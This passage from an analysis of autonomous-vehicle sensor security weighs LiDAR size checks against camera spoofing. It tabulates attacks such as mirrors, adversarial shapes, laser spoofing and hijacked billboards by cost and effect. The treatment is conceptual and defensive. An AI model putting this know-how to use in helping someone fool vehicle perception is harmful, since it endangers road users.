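Supporters of geometric checks can argue that even an imperfect check forces an attacker to do more than apply paint. The table compares what each attack requires and how it affects the measurement.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on the measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, print or projected picture | Ordinary materials or a projector | Almost none |
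| Mirror | About $60 of mirrors at the roadside | Can add a phantom of realistic size or hide a real object |
| Shape designed to fool detectors | A manufactured object and repeated tests on a detector | None; the points lie on a real surface |
| External laser | Equipment that can track the sensor | Can add false points or remove real ones |
| Laser and projected picture | Two synchronised devices aimed at the same vehicle | Can add a phantom that matches a false label |

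The argument is strongest for attacks that work from a screen. Someone who gains control of a digital billboard can remotely show a false pedestrian to every passing car. A size check can reject the picture if its dimensions are wrong. To get it past the check with a laser attack, the attacker would need equipment near the road and a clear line of sight to each vehicle's sensor.

Hiding a car from both sensors is also harder than hiding it from the camera alone, because the attacker must use a laser to remove the car's points from the point cloud for as long as the approaching vehicle needs to detect it, whereas camouflage can stay in place all day. The LiDAR check does not make it harder to change the number on a speed-limit sign.

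The argument is much weaker if the attacker only wants a vehicle to stop. Mirrors are cheap and can make a vehicle brake without any false label from the camera. Bouferroum and colleagues cite a study in which cardboard boxes beside the road made cautious driving software stop permanently. The boxes were real and measured correctly, so neither a size check nor a more secure LiDAR would have prevented the stop.
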